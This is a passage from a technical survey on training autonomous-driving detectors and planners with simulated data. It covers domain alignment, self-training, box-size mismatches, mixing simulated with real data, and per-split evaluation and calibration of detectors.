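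COCO already contains labelled real cars, which qualifies the COCO result. In experiments by Tremblay and colleagues, a detector with COCO weights and no further training scored 56.1 on KITTI's cars, and training on randomized synthetic images raised the score to 83.7. Some of the apparent transfer from a simulator can therefore come from real labels in the pretraining data.

### The UrbanTwin entries and their use of real data

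The UrbanTwin challenge, which Chen and Kuo entered, allows only synthetic data in detector training. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-source Collaborative Training and Class-aware Fusion for Sim2Real Roadside LiDAR 3D Detection*, combined detectors trained on several synthetic sources, all derived from 10,000 simulated scans of a roadside site:

1. A diffusion model called RangeLDM redrew 2,000 scans with the sparser return pattern of a real sensor. About 72% of the points and 97% of the labelled objects survived.
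2. The researchers resampled each redrawn scan to exactly 50,000 points, to stop the point count from varying.
3. During training, they resized the pedestrians in those scans to real dimensions and deleted some of their points.

They trained four detectors of the same design, one on the redrawn scans, one on the resampled scans and two on the scans with altered pedestrians. Under a fixed rule, truck detections come from the first two, vehicle detections from the last two, and pedestrian detections from a single detector. The system reached an mAP of 45.2 on the hidden real test scans. The researchers credit the collaboration between sources, but they report only the final score on those scans, so we can't tell whether four specialised detectors beat one detector trained on everything.

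All of the entry's training labels were synthetic, but the team checked the design on 370 public real frames and took the pedestrian dimensions from real measurements. Luo and colleagues do not state which scans RangeLDM was trained on. If those scans were real, they also shaped the entry's training data.

Stronger entries on the same track used more real data. Chen and Kuo reached 50.1 and the winning entry 60.0. The winners estimated how often each beam returns from unlabelled real scans, and used 500 labelled real scans to choose models and set post-processing constants. The rules permit this because the winners did not train on real scans, but a developer with no labels could not repeat it.

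### Hiding the difference between simulated and real features

Adversarial alignment uses unlabelled real recordings to make the backbone's features look the same in both domains. It adds a small classifier D that receives the features F(x) of a frame and estimates the probability that the frame is real. For a batch of B frames, with y = 1 for a real frame and y = 0 for a simulated one, the classifier minimises

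L_dom = −(1/B) Σᵢ [ yᵢ · log D(F(xᵢ)) + (1 − yᵢ) · log(1 − D(F(xᵢ))) ]

The backbone has the opposite aim. It should keep the detection loss L_det low on the labelled simulated frames while making L_dom high. If θ_F are the backbone's weights, η the learning rate and β the weight of the alignment, one update is

θ_F ← θ_F − η · ( ∂L_det/∂θ_F − β · ∂L_dom/∂θ_F )

In practice, a gradient reversal layer between the backbone and the classifier does this. It passes the features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −β during backpropagation. If the detection gradient for one backbone weight is 0.30, the classifier's gradient is 0.50 and β is 0.1, the backbone uses 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 for that weight.

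If the domain classifier gives every frame a probability of 0.9 for the correct domain, its loss is 0.11. If it can only guess, it gives 0.5 and its loss is 0.69. A loss that stays near 0.69 means this classifier can no longer separate simulated from real features. In the Ben-David bound, this corresponds to a smaller distance between the domains, but not to a lower error for the best single model on both domains.

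The content gap is a problem here too. If pedestrians appear in more simulated frames than real ones, the features that indicate a pedestrian also indicate a simulated frame, so the reversed gradient weakens them. An image translator erases pedestrians for the same reason. Detectors are also harder to transfer because objects cover only a small part of an image. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe work in which aligning whole images gave detectors only limited gains because the background dominated the comparison.

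Kay and colleagues tested both levels of alignment on transfer from Sim10k to Cityscapes. Their unaligned detector scored 70.8. Aligning whole images gave 71.8, aligning the features of individual boxes gave 73.3, and doing both gave 71.5. In another experiment, with fog added to the target images, alignment added up to 2.6 points on its own but no more than 0.2 on top of self-training. They left alignment out of their own method because it also made training less stable.

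Lavoie and colleagues replaced the domain classifier with a frozen DINOv2 model. They run images from both domains through it and train the detector's backbone to produce similar features for every patch. The loss is one minus the cosine similarity between the two sets of features, averaged over the patches. This loss doesn't reward the backbone for removing information about pedestrians from its features. On the shift from Cityscapes to BDD100K, this method raised mAP from 28.5 to 32.5 before self-training began.

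### Self-training with a teacher and a student

Self-training uses the detector's own predictions on unlabelled real frames as labels, called pseudo-labels. Most versions keep two copies of the detector, a teacher that makes the labels and a student that learns from them. Unlike in imitation learning, neither copy has privileged information.

Both copies start from the detector trained in simulation. Suppose the next real frame shows the residential street from earlier, with the pedestrian now half visible beside the van.

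1. The teacher receives a lightly altered copy of the frame, perhaps flipped or rescaled. It reports the van with a confidence of 0.92, a car further on with 0.85 and the pedestrian with 0.55.
2. The software keeps predictions above a threshold, here 0.8. The van and the car become pseudo-labels, and the pedestrian is dropped.
3. The student receives a heavily altered copy of the same frame, with changed colours and blanked-out patches. It gives the van only 0.60, so the loss for that box is −log 0.60 = 0.51. The student also trains on simulated frames with true labels in the same step.
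4. The update changes the student's weights. One weight, for example, drops from 0.500 to 0.480.
5. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's:

θ_teacher ← α · θ_teacher + (1 − α) · θ_student

With α = 0.9996, the value Lavoie and colleagues use, the teacher's copy of that weight becomes 0.9996 · 0.500 + 0.0004 · 0.480 = 0.499992. If the student's weight stayed at 0.480, the teacher's would take about 1,730 steps to move halfway there. One bad batch therefore hardly affects the labels, but a lasting change in the student reaches the teacher.

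Much of the gain comes from making the teacher a moving average of the student. Kay and colleagues adapted a detector from clear to artificially foggy street images. It scored 51.9 without adaptation, 52.9 with labels from a teacher that never changed, 53.8 when the student labelled its own frames, and 63.5 with the moving-average teacher. Strong alterations to the student's images mattered about as much. The score was 52.6 with only flips and rescaling, and 63.1 when the training also changed colours and erased patches. Training also has to keep the true source labels, since removing them lowered the score from 64.5 to 59.3.

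### When the teacher is wrong

In the worked step, the half-visible pedestrian fell below the threshold, so the student is trained to treat her as background. If the student also gives her 0.55, its loss at that spot is −log(1 − 0.55) = 0.80, and the update pushes the score down. The teacher shifts the same way a little later and becomes less likely to label the next pedestrian. The procedure uses no human labels, so nothing in it corrects the mistake.

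A lower threshold would keep her, but it would also keep more false alarms. If the teacher mistook bins and bollards for people, as Chen and Kuo's detector did, the student would learn the same mistake from wrongly labelled real images. Published thresholds vary widely. Lavoie and colleagues use 0.8, while the self-training baseline in *Domain Adaptive Object Detection via Dual-Stream Bilevel-Cycle Optimization* (2026) uses 0.45.

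Another option is to drop the threshold and train the student to match the teacher's actual scores, so the pedestrian's target would be 0.55. Kay and colleagues adopted this method, but in their comparison it scored 64.0 against 63.7 for ordinary pseudo-labels, a difference within the variation between runs.

A high confidence threshold might at least help with the simulator's labels for hidden objects. If a detector predicts a hidden pedestrian behind every parked van with confidence 0.3, those predictions fall below the threshold and produce no pseudo-labels, so the student learns to report nothing there on real frames. The simulated frames in the same batch still include boxes for hidden people. A network that can tell simulated images from real ones could learn to report hidden people only in the simulated ones, but nobody seems to have tested this.

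How well self-training works depends on the first teacher, as Lavoie and colleagues show for the shift from Cityscapes to BDD100K. In the first column of their results below, the detector trained only on Cityscapes. In the second, it made its own labels with a moving-average teacher. In the third, a separate detector made the labels once, in advance. That detector was the largest DINOv2 model, kept frozen, with a new head trained only on Cityscapes labels. The runs in the third column also used the DINOv2 feature loss.

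| Student | Source data only | Own teacher | DINOv2 labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 backbone | 29.1 | 30.1 | 47.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 backbone | 37.9 | 42.7 | 52.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, small vision transformer | 43.9 | 47.1 | 53.9 |
| FCOS, a single-stage detector | 33.1 | 33.1 | 51.8 |

The weakest student gained one point from its own teacher. FCOS gained nothing, because its accuracy collapsed as soon as it began to learn from its own labels. Its score of 33.1 is from before the collapse. Lavoie and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.3 to 0.8, and its accuracy collapsed each time.

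Most of the improvement in the third column comes from better labels. With the VGG-16 backbone and adversarial alignment, changing only the labeller raised mAP from 31.8 to 46.8, while changing only the alignment method raised it to 35.3. A student can outperform its labeller. When a smaller DINOv2 model provided the labels, it scored 42.7 and the student scored 46.0, probably because the student learned from only the most confident of those labels, along with the true source labels.

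This approach is promising for simulated data because a developer could train the labeller's head in CARLA and then use it to label real recordings. But both datasets in this experiment are real. A labeller trained on simulated boxes would still learn the simulator's conventions, including its box sizes.

### Box sizes carried over from the source

Pseudo-labels pass a teacher detector's errors in object size on to the student. The teacher's confidence score mostly reflects whether something is a car, so a box that is too short can easily pass the threshold. The student then learns to predict short boxes on real data.

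Researchers in 3D detection first met this problem when transferring detectors between countries. According to Chen and Kuo, *Train in Germany, Test in the USA* (Wang et al., 2020) showed that differences in object size are the main cause of the gap between real driving datasets, and that rescaling the source objects to the target's average size recovers much of the lost performance. ST3D (2021), which became a standard example of self-training for LiDAR detectors, randomly scales the labelled source objects up and down before self-training starts, so that the first teacher model is not tied to one size.

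Simulated cars can differ in size from the target site's real cars by more than real cars from another country do. In the simulated copy of the Hannover site, cars measure about 3.4 × 1.4 m and reach 1.2 m above the ground, while the real labels are 4.0 × 1.8 m and 1.5 m. A box of the simulated size placed entirely inside a box of the real size overlaps it by 5.7 / 10.8 = 0.53. This is barely above the 0.5 that the UrbanTwin challenge requires, so a small position error makes the box fail. Self-training would not raise this overlap.

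Chen and Kuo enlarged the simulated cars to the median size of real cars and kept more of the laser points on them. Retraining three detectors on these scans raised average precision for cars from 55.7–57.0 to 62.3–63.6. The experiment does not separate the effects of size and point density, and the sizes came from labelled real frames.

In the data that Luo and colleagues used, simulated pedestrians were about 1.84 m long and real ones 0.74 m. A box of the simulated size, even perfectly centred on a real pedestrian, could reach an overlap of only 0.35. The simulated length suggests that many of these "pedestrians" were cyclists, which would fit the lack of walking people in the organisers' simulated sites. Resizing the simulated pedestrians and deleting some of their points raised average precision for pedestrians from 0 to 14.2 in a check on 50 frames.

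*SimFuse3D* (2026) addresses the mismatch between a pseudo-box and the points inside it. Where the detector finds an object in an unlabelled scan, the method inserts a labelled object from the source data at the same position and heading, and uses that object's exact box, which fits its points. But the box keeps the source object's size, so a simulator whose cars are all too small would need correcting first.

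A developer without any 3D labels has few ways to find the right box sizes. Manufacturers' dimensions would give the true sizes of common vehicles, but human annotators often draw smaller boxes. Matching the annotators' convention for a benchmark requires at least some of their labels.

### Scores before and after adaptation

Evaluating any of these methods fairly requires three scores for the same detector: unadapted, adapted, and oracle. Kay and colleagues found that researchers had often got the unadapted score wrong. The adaptation methods used strong image alterations and averaged the detector's weights over training, but the unadapted baselines did neither, although neither technique needs target data. Adding both to the baseline raised its score on foggy images by 7.2 points.

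They rebuilt five published methods in one code base with the same backbone and training settings. One of them, Probabilistic Teacher, had a published score of 55.1 on the step from Sim10k to Cityscapes, against a published baseline of 35.5, an apparent gain of almost 20 points. In the fair comparison, it scored 64.3 against 61.4 for the unadapted detector with ImageNet weights, and 70.6 against 76.8 with COCO weights. With COCO weights, all five methods scored below the unadapted detector, and the one built on image translation was 18 points below it. Several papers had also reported adapted detectors that outperformed their oracles, but none of the five methods outperformed a properly trained oracle on any of the three benchmarks.

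Their own method, ALDI++, uses self-training without alignment and starts from a stronger teacher, trained on the source data with strong image alterations and averaged weights. The table shows how much of the gap to the oracle it closed, with Lavoie and colleagues' result on real data for comparison. All scores are for 2D boxes that overlap the true box by at least half.

| Shift and detector | Before | After | Oracle | Gap closed |
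|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated to real, ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights (2024) | 61.4 | 69.1 | 83.3 | 35% |
| Simulated to real, ResNet-50 with COCO weights (2024) | 76.8 | 78.2 | 86.1 | 15% |
| Simulated to real, vision transformer (2024) | 81.7 | 81.8 | 89.8 | 1% |
| Cityscapes to BDD100K, VGG-16 (2025) | 29.1 | 47.8 | 54.4 | 74% |

Adaptation helped less as the starting model improved. It produced no measurable gain with the vision transformer, even though that detector still scored eight points below its oracle. Changing the backbone and its pretraining added 20 points, more than any adaptation method in the comparison.

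Later work partly supports this picture. Lavoie and colleagues gained between zero and five points from a detector's own teacher, similar to the gains in the fair comparison. They gained much more from a labeller with a far bigger pretrained backbone than the student's. This supports the view that pretraining matters more than the adaptation procedure, although a small detector that has to run in a car can also benefit from a larger model's pretraining.

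The way papers report results has changed less. *Foundation Model Priors Enhance Object Focus in Feature Space* (2025) reports an unadapted score of 32.0 from Sim10k to Cityscapes, about half the fair baseline. This baseline may not be weak, since the detectors may differ, but a gain measured from 32.0 is hard to compare with one measured from 61.4 or 76.8. Research in 2026 still uses the same benchmark, which covers only 2D boxes around cars and so does not measure errors in distance, length or heading.

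The 2026 roadside LiDAR results do cover 3D boxes, but without an oracle they don't show how far the winning entry's 60.0 is from what the same detectors would score if trained on labelled scans from that intersection.

### Choosing a model without labels

Almost every result above depends indirectly on labelled real data, because researchers chose the threshold, the number of training steps and the best of several models by checking scores on labelled target images. Kay and colleagues acknowledge this for their own experiments and for all published work in the field, and regard the results as an upper bound. Tremblay and colleagues went further, stopping training when the score on the test images levelled off and reporting only the best result.

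Even a labelled validation set can mislead if it is small or comes from the wrong place. Chen and Kuo's detector had a car average precision of 88 on its first validation frames, from Hannover, but 65 on the test frames. Correcting truck lengths gained 9.6 points in validation but lost 2.1 in the test, because the validation set contained only a few different trucks. Corrections for consistent differences, such as box size or sensor position, typically kept between a quarter and three quarters of their validation gain in the test.

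Without labelled real data, a developer might not notice a failure like the FCOS collapse, in which the detector grew worse while training continued normally. In practice, the developer therefore needs at least a few hundred labelled real frames, recorded under the conditions in which the car will drive. The developer also has to decide how many of these to train on and how many to keep for checking the detector.

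## Combining simulated data with labelled real data

A developer who can afford to label some real recordings can train a detector on both labelled real frames and simulated ones. How much the simulated frames help depends on when they are used in training and how many real frames are used with them.

### Training schedules

The simplest schedule is to train on simulated data first and then fine-tune on real data alone. The final weights fit real sensors and human labelling habits, but the detector can forget what it learned only from simulated data. Suppose the simulator supplied thousands of motorcycles and the real set holds a few hundred. During fine-tuning, nearly every update comes from cars and pedestrians, and nothing in the loss protects what the network learned about motorcycles. When further training made the Roach planner worse, Jia and colleagues attributed the decline to forgetting.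 Developers can limit forgetting by lowering the learning rate, so that each real batch changes the weights less, or by freezing part of the network.

Co-training puts simulated and real frames in the same batches. This keeps the simulated motorcycles in the loss until training ends, but it also keeps all the simulator's flaws there. Simulated frames can also far outnumber real ones because they are easy to produce. LEAD contains about a million simulated frames, while the training set of NAVSIM, the benchmark built from real recordings, has 103,000. Batches drawn at random from both would be about 91% simulated.

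Another option is to start with batches of mostly simulated frames and lower the simulated share until only real frames remain. Suppose the share falls linearly from 100% to zero over 30 epochs (passes through the training data), and 90 epochs of real data follow. Simulated frames then make up the equivalent of 15 of the 120 epochs, an eighth of the training. The long final stretch on real data can still make the network forget what it learned from simulation.

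### What the ratio changes

If λ is the share of simulated frames in each batch, training minimises

L = λ · L_sim + (1 − λ) · L_real

The ratio matters most where simulated and real labels disagree. In the earlier example, pedestrians stand behind 30% of simulated vans and 1% of real ones. If vans are equally common in both sets and the network cannot tell a simulated van from a real one, its best score for a hidden pedestrian is

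λ · 0.30 + (1 − λ) · 0.01

The value is 0.27 when 91% of the frames are simulated, 0.16 when half are, and 0.07 when 20% are. It returns to 0.01 if the schedule ends with enough training on real data alone.

Box sizes respond differently, because an absolute-error loss is minimised by predicting the median label. For the parked van that the simulator labels as 6 m long and annotators label as 5 m, the best prediction is 5 m when λ is below one half and 6 m when it is above. Human labels vary from van to van, so the real change would be more gradual, but a modest excess of simulated vans could still shift most predicted boxes to the simulator's convention.

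The simulator's share of frames can also differ from its share of objects. If simulated frames contain five times as many motorcycles per frame as real ones, a batch with 20% simulated frames gets 56% of its motorcycles from the simulator.

A large network can often distinguish rendered frames from real ones, and it may then learn to label the two kinds differently. This makes contradictory labels less harmful, but the simulated frames also do less to improve predictions on real ones.

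Nobody can calculate the best λ in advance, so developers train with several values and compare the results on held-out labelled real frames. The differences are often no larger than the spread between two runs with the same value, so each value needs several runs.

### LEAD's tests on real recordings

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether their CARLA data could improve a driving model's performance on real recordings. They used a camera-only version of TransFuser v6 because not every benchmark includes LiDAR or radar. They matched the simulated cameras to those of each benchmark and used the CARLA frames only for perception labels, so all driving labels came from real data.

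In *Supplementary Material for LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues used about 60 simple checks on the simulator's records to sort simulated frames into groups, such as dense junctions, sharp curves or scenes with pedestrians. They sampled the difficult groups more often and used at most 100,000 CARLA frames per epoch. For NAVSIM, they discarded scenes at night and in bad weather to match its training set. This narrows the content gap for the benchmark, but a developer whose car has to drive at night would want to keep the night scenes.

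The NAVSIM schedule was the fade-out type, with 30 epochs on mixed data followed by 90 on real data alone. For Waymo's end-to-end driving benchmark, the model trained for 30 epochs on CARLA and then for another 30 on Waymo recordings, although the supplement describes the second phase as a mixture of the two. The model trained without CARLA took the same total number of training steps, so extra computation cannot explain a gain.

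All three tests score a planned path. NAVSIM v1 scores the next four seconds as

score = collision · road · (5 · gap + 5 · progress + 2 · comfort) / 12

where each term lies between 0 and 1. A safe, comfortable plan that makes 80% of the possible progress scores 0.92, and a plan that causes a collision scores 0. NAVSIM v2 adds more rules and a second stage. In that stage, the planner starts from positions slightly off the recorded path and receives images rendered by Gaussian splatting. The benchmark multiplies the scores of the two stages, so 60% and 40% give 24%. On the Waymo benchmark, human raters have scored three possible paths per scene from 0 to 10, and a prediction close to one of them gets that path's score.

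| Model | NAVSIM v1 | NAVSIM v2 | Waymo end-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that receives only the car's own motion | 65.6 | 12.7 | 7.31 |
| Older camera-only TransFuser | 83.8 | 23.1 | not reported |
| New network, real data only | 85.4 | 28.3 | 7.51 |
| New network, with CARLA perception data | 86.4 | 31.4 | 7.76 |
| Reference driver | 94.5 | 51.3 | 8.10 |

The reference is a human driver on NAVSIM v1 and Waymo, and a planner with ground truth on NAVSIM v2.

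The NAVSIM gains are probably too large to be due to chance. Over three training runs, Nguyen and colleagues found that adding CARLA data raised the score from 85.1 ± 0.4 to 86.4 ± 0.3 on NAVSIM v1 and from 28.3 ± 0.8 to 31.4 ± 1.0 on v2. Both gains are about three times the spread between runs, or two and a half times on v1 if the baseline is the 85.4 in the table. The fade-out made little difference. Mixing without it scored 86.2 ± 0.4 on v1 and 30.8 ± 1.0 on v2, only 0.2 and 0.6 points lower, which is within the spread.

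For Waymo, Nguyen and colleagues report no spread in the scores, and they picked the best epoch using the same validation set that produced the final score. The gain of 0.25 points could therefore be partly luck. But it is large for this benchmark, where only 0.79 points separate a human driver from a network that receives no images. The gain may be large because Waymo supplies the driven paths for this benchmark but no boxes or maps, so CARLA was the only source of perception labels, whereas NAVSIM already has such labels.

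The NAVSIM comparison may be flawed. According to the supplement, the model without CARLA data was trained only on driven paths, which would mean it didn't use NAVSIM's own boxes and maps. Some of the gain from adding CARLA data could then come from perception training of any kind. Training a comparison model on NAVSIM's real perception labels, without simulated frames, would show how much.

Nguyen and colleagues have not shown a benefit in closed-loop driving on real roads, where each decision changes what the cameras record next, and they leave this for future work. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes a driving model that used a different kind of simulated data. It trained in simulators built from real driving data and then ran in a driver-assistance system on real roads.

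Better perception probably explains the higher scores, since CARLA contributed only perception labels. But the benchmarks don't score detections, so the results don't show how many more pedestrians or vans the model detected.

### Rare classes or more frames

An extra training example should help a detector most in classes with few examples. Suppose a detector trained on 500,000 cars and 12,000 motorcycles misses 20% of cars and 50% of motorcycles, and that each doubling of a class's examples cuts its miss rate by a fifth. If simulated examples help as much as real ones, adding 12,000 of each class lowers the miss rate from 50% to 40% for motorcycles, but only from 20% to 19.8% for cars.

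*SynthDrive* inserted generated 3D models into nuScenes recordings and trained BEVFormer, a camera-based detector, on the original data plus the altered frames. Adding 20% synthetic data raised mAP by 2.1 points, the nuScenes detection score by 1.7 and average precision for motorcycles by 4.0. Adding 50% raised mAP by the same 2.1 points but the nuScenes detection score by only 0.9.

In the 50% run, most of the improvement came from the seven classes that were not targeted. Among the three target classes, average precision rose by 4.4 points for motorcycles and 0.6 for traffic cones, and fell by 0.1 for construction vehicles. Because nuScenes averages over ten classes, these three account for only 0.5 of the 2.1-point gain. The other seven must have gained 2.3 points each on average.

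The inserted objects may have helped with common classes too, for example by partly hiding the cars behind them. Longer training could also be responsible, if the larger dataset meant more training steps. The researchers report a single score for each setting, so the spread between runs is unknown. A useful control would repeat the real motorcycle frames more often to make training equally long.

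Construction vehicles, a rare class and the weakest of the three target classes at 10.5, did not improve with simulated examples, perhaps because the generated vehicles differ too much from those in the test recordings. Simulated data can also help a class that is not rare in absolute terms. In the researchers' 2D test, adding about 40,000 synthetic boxes for A-frame signs helped even though there were already 160,000 real ones.

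Distant objects can be scarce in real labels even when their class is common. NVIDIA's *Bringing Far-Field Objects into Focus with Synthetic Data for Camera-Based AV Perception* addresses the shortage of accurate real labels beyond 200 m. The company generated nearly 100,000 images containing about 371,000 cars up to 350 m away, and trained on these together with real data. For cars between 190 and 200 m away, NVIDIA reports that the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, improved by up to 33%. Cars are the most common class in driving data, so this gain probably came from adding distant examples rather than from simply adding more frames.

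### Extra scenes rebuilt from real drives

Tian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SimScale*, kept the real data fixed and added as much simulated data as they could. They trained planners rather than detectors. Their simulated scenes come from NAVSIM's training recordings, which they rebuilt with Gaussian splatting:

1. The software moves the car off the path its human driver took, by up to 20 m along the road, 2 m sideways and 20° in heading. The surrounding vehicles respond according to the Intelligent Driver Model.
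2. From the new position, a stand-in expert plans the next four seconds. One version returns to the point the human driver reached. The other is PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner, which uses ground truth to find the best way forward.
3. The software renders the camera images and discards scenes with collisions, broken traffic rules or poor reconstructions.

This produced 147,000 scenes with the first expert and 237,000 with the second. Tian and colleagues then trained three kinds of planner on random mixtures of real and simulated scenes. The table shows scores before and after adding the simulated scenes, using the best variant for each planner. The first two columns are the two stages of NAVSIM v2's hard test, and the last column is a larger test of ordinary driving.

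| Planner | Hard test, real images | Hard test, rendered images | Ordinary driving, real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF, predicts one path | 61.3 → 66.3 | 39.2 → 44.8 | 81.5 → 84.4 |
| DiffusionDrive, can represent several paths | 66.7 → 67.5 | 40.5 → 46.8 | 84.2 → 85.9 |
| GTRS-Dense, scores a list of paths, small backbone | 67.1 → 72.4 | 55.8 → 63.4 | 82.3 → 84.6 |
| GTRS-Dense, large backbone | 70.4 → 72.5 | 58.5 → 65.4 | 84.0 → 84.8 |

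Every planner improved in every column, but each gained most on the rendered images of the hard test. Those test scenes start from positions off the human path, which the simulated data was meant to cover. They also use the same rendering technique as the simulated training images, so some of the gain may come from having trained on similar images. The gains of 0.8 to 2.9 points in ordinary driving are a better guide to performance on real camera images.

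The best mixing ratio depended on the planner. LTF improved until there was one simulated scene for every real one, then got worse. DiffusionDrive kept improving roughly linearly as simulated scenes were added. Each rebuilt scene comes with several reasonable paths, for example one to each side of an obstacle, and a planner that predicts a single path, as LTF does, is pushed towards their average, which can run into the obstacle. Detectors rarely face this problem, because a visible van has one correct box, so the one-to-one limit may not apply to them.

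Extra scenes also helped more when they contained something new. GTRS-Dense with its large backbone scored 46.7 on the hard test when given about 120,000 scenes in which traffic reacted to the car, compared with 45.6 when given 141,000 scenes in which traffic did not react. Scenes from the expert that always returned to the human path stopped helping earlier than those from PDM-Closed.

In the supplement to *SimScale* (2026), Tian and colleagues tested the effect of rendering quality by comparing equal numbers of well and poorly reconstructed scenes. Adding the well-reconstructed scenes gave better results in all eight comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.6 points, but adding the poorly reconstructed ones was still better than using no simulated data. When they varied the amount of real data from 10,000 to 100,000 scenes and kept the ratio of simulated to real scenes fixed, the relative gain from simulation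 did not clearly shrink.

GTRS-Dense can train on simulated scenes without copying any path, by learning to predict how well each candidate path would score. Trained this way, it scored 48.0 on the hard test, against 47.7 when it also copied PDM-Closed. This result supports LEAD's decision to leave out the expert's driving.

SimScale doesn't save any labelling, because each reconstruction starts from the 3D boxes of the original recording. *SynAD* (2025) avoids reconstruction and rendering by using a network to turn synthetic traffic scenarios, drawn on a map, directly into BEV features. The driving model can train on these alongside real data. This avoids the difference in appearance between rendered and real images, but a detector can't learn to recognise objects from the synthetic data because it contains no images.

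### Leaving simulation out

Developers can also focus on using more real data. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) comes from KE:SAI, a research group that includes Nguyen and several of his LEAD colleagues. It describes a camera-based driving model trained on about 1,800 hours of public driving data. About 1,650 hours come from the Physical AI AV dataset, 124 from nuPlan and 7 from the training scenes of AlpaSim, a driving simulator, and none come from CARLA.

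In the first of three training stages, the network learns only perception, by predicting BEV segmentation and boxes from the front camera's current image and one from one second earlier. The second stage adds a planner, which receives the car's speed and learns from human driving. In the third, the backbone is frozen and the planner also receives up to three target points along the route. Training drops each point with a probability of 91%, so about three quarters of the examples have none (0.91³ ≈ 0.75) and the planner cannot simply steer towards them. Withholding speed and target points at first prevents the network from relying on them instead of the images.

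The whole process takes less than a day on one machine with eight GPUs. KE:SAI reports results similar to the best comparable models on six benchmarks, and better results in AlpaSim than NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, which trained on 80,000 hours of private data.

The first stage needs boxes and BEV maps for real recordings, and people are unlikely to have drawn them by hand. Labelling software produced nuPlan's object labels. Software probably produced the boxes in the Physical AI AV dataset too, because annotators would need about 175,000 hours, or almost 90 person-years, to label it even with the fastest tool in Greer and colleagues' estimate. This figure assumes that the traffic is as dense as in nuScenes and that annotators label it at the same rate.

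Labelling software weakens the main argument for simulation because it makes labels for real images cheap too. The software makes errors that a simulator does not, but it labels objects that real sensors recorded, so its labels have fewer of the problems with hidden pedestrians and box conventions.

The KE:SAI group did not compare its recipe with a version that included CARLA frames, so its results don't show whether simulated data still helps. LEAD's gains came with much smaller real datasets, such as the Waymo training set, which has 2,037 recordings of 20 seconds, or about 11 hours. No published experiment seems to have added simulated perception data to a real set of 1,800 hours. If simulated data still helps at that scale, it is most likely to help with objects that labelling software has little data on, such as cars 200 m away, and with events missing from the recordings, such as a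 child running into the road.

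## Testing a simulation-trained detector for use on the road

Developers have to test whether a detector is good enough to put in a car, whatever mix of simulated and real data they trained it on. A benchmark's mAP is a poor guide because it averages over situations that differ greatly in importance to a driver.

### What one mAP figure hides

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, 9,000 in plain view and 1,000 half hidden behind parked vehicles. Two detectors find these shares of them:

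| Detector | In plain view | Half hidden | All pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 91.5% |
| B | 98% | 40% | 92.2% |

Detector B has the better total, but it misses more of the half-hidden pedestrians (600, against 400 for detector A), who are the most likely to step out in front of the car.

A developer should therefore split the results by distance, occlusion, class, weather and sensor state, because simulated training gives a specific reason to check each one. In the race-car experiment, the loss appeared at close and long range but not at medium range. Labels for hidden objects distort the detector's output around parked vehicles. CARLA has no trailers or construction vehicles, so a detector trained only there has had no examples of either. Rain adds and removes laser points in ways that a basic simulator does not model, and simulated sensors are clean and perfectly mounted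 unless somebody programs in dirt or misalignment.

Three distance bands, three levels of occlusion, ten classes, four kinds of weather and three sensor states make 1,080 combinations. A test set of 100,000 labelled objects would average 93 per combination and leave many empty. It is more practical to report results for each split separately and add the few most dangerous combinations, such as half-hidden pedestrians within 20 m at night.

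KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) raises a similar concern that a better average on a driving benchmark can hide a weakness in one skill. The group is exploring Item Response Theory, a method from educational testing that estimates both the difficulty of each test item and the ability of each candidate.

### Weighting errors by their effect on driving

Misses within one group can still differ in importance. One way to account for this is a weighted miss rate,

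weighted miss rate = Σᵢ wᵢ · mᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

where mᵢ is 1 if the detector missed object i and 0 if it found it, and wᵢ is the weight of that object.

The braking rule from the discussion of planners can supply the weights. In the earlier example, the car was travelling at 10 m/s, and detecting a pedestrian 12 m ahead half a second late doubled the required deceleration from 5 to 10 m/s². For a pedestrian 40 m ahead, the same delay raises it only from 1.3 to 1.5 m/s². If the weight is the extra deceleration that the delay causes, the near pedestrian counts about 25 times as much as the far one.

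This rule gives no weight to a pedestrian on the pavement because she is outside the car's path, although she could be in it two seconds later. False alarms also need weights, because they caused most of the changes in the planner's safety loss in Cong and Luong's test on recorded drives.

A developer can avoid choosing weights by running the planner on both the true and the detected objects and scoring the difference between the two plans. The result depends on the planner, as it did for Cong and Luong's two planners, so a new planner would need a new test.

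### Confidence on unfamiliar input

A planner also relies on the detector's confidence scores. A detector is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the boxes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the boxes into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its boxes that are correct:

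ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · | correct_b − confidence_b |

Here n_b is the number of boxes in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a detector trained in simulation outputs 1,000 boxes on real recordings:

| Boxes | Average confidence | Share correct | Confidence after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 250 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 150 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The error is 0.6 · 0.15 + 0.25 · 0.10 = 0.115. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw output z by a constant T before turning it into a confidence:

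p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

Setting T = 2 gives the confidences in the last column and lowers the error to about 0.03, although the lowest bin gets worse. The order of the boxes does not change, so the mAP stays the same. A detector can have a good mAP and badly wrong confidences, which matters when the planner brakes for detections above a fixed confidence.

The developer has to fit T on labelled real frames. In the example of pedestrians hidden behind vans, a score of 0.3 at every van was perfectly calibrated in the simulator but 30 times too high on the street. The calibration error covers only the boxes the detector outputs, so a missed pedestrian adds nothing to it.

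A detector's confidence can stay high, or even rise, on input unlike anything in its training data. The last step of a typical detector is a weighted sum of features, and nothing limits that sum to the range it had in training. If an unfamiliar object triggers the "upright and person-sized" features twice as strongly as any simulated pedestrian did, a raw output of 2.2 becomes 4.4, and the confidence rises from 0.90 to 0.99. Something like this may explain why Chen and Kuo's LiDAR detector classified bins and posts as pedestrians with high confidence.

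### What a run-time monitor can catch

A run-time monitor is software that checks the detector while the car is driving. Some failures are easy to catch from the sensor data. A blocked lens darkens part of every image, and a dirty LiDAR returns fewer points from the same directions in every sweep. The monitor can also look for disagreement between sensors, such as a solid LiDAR cluster in the lane where the camera detector detects nothing, or for a pedestrian who vanishes from the object list in the middle of an open street.

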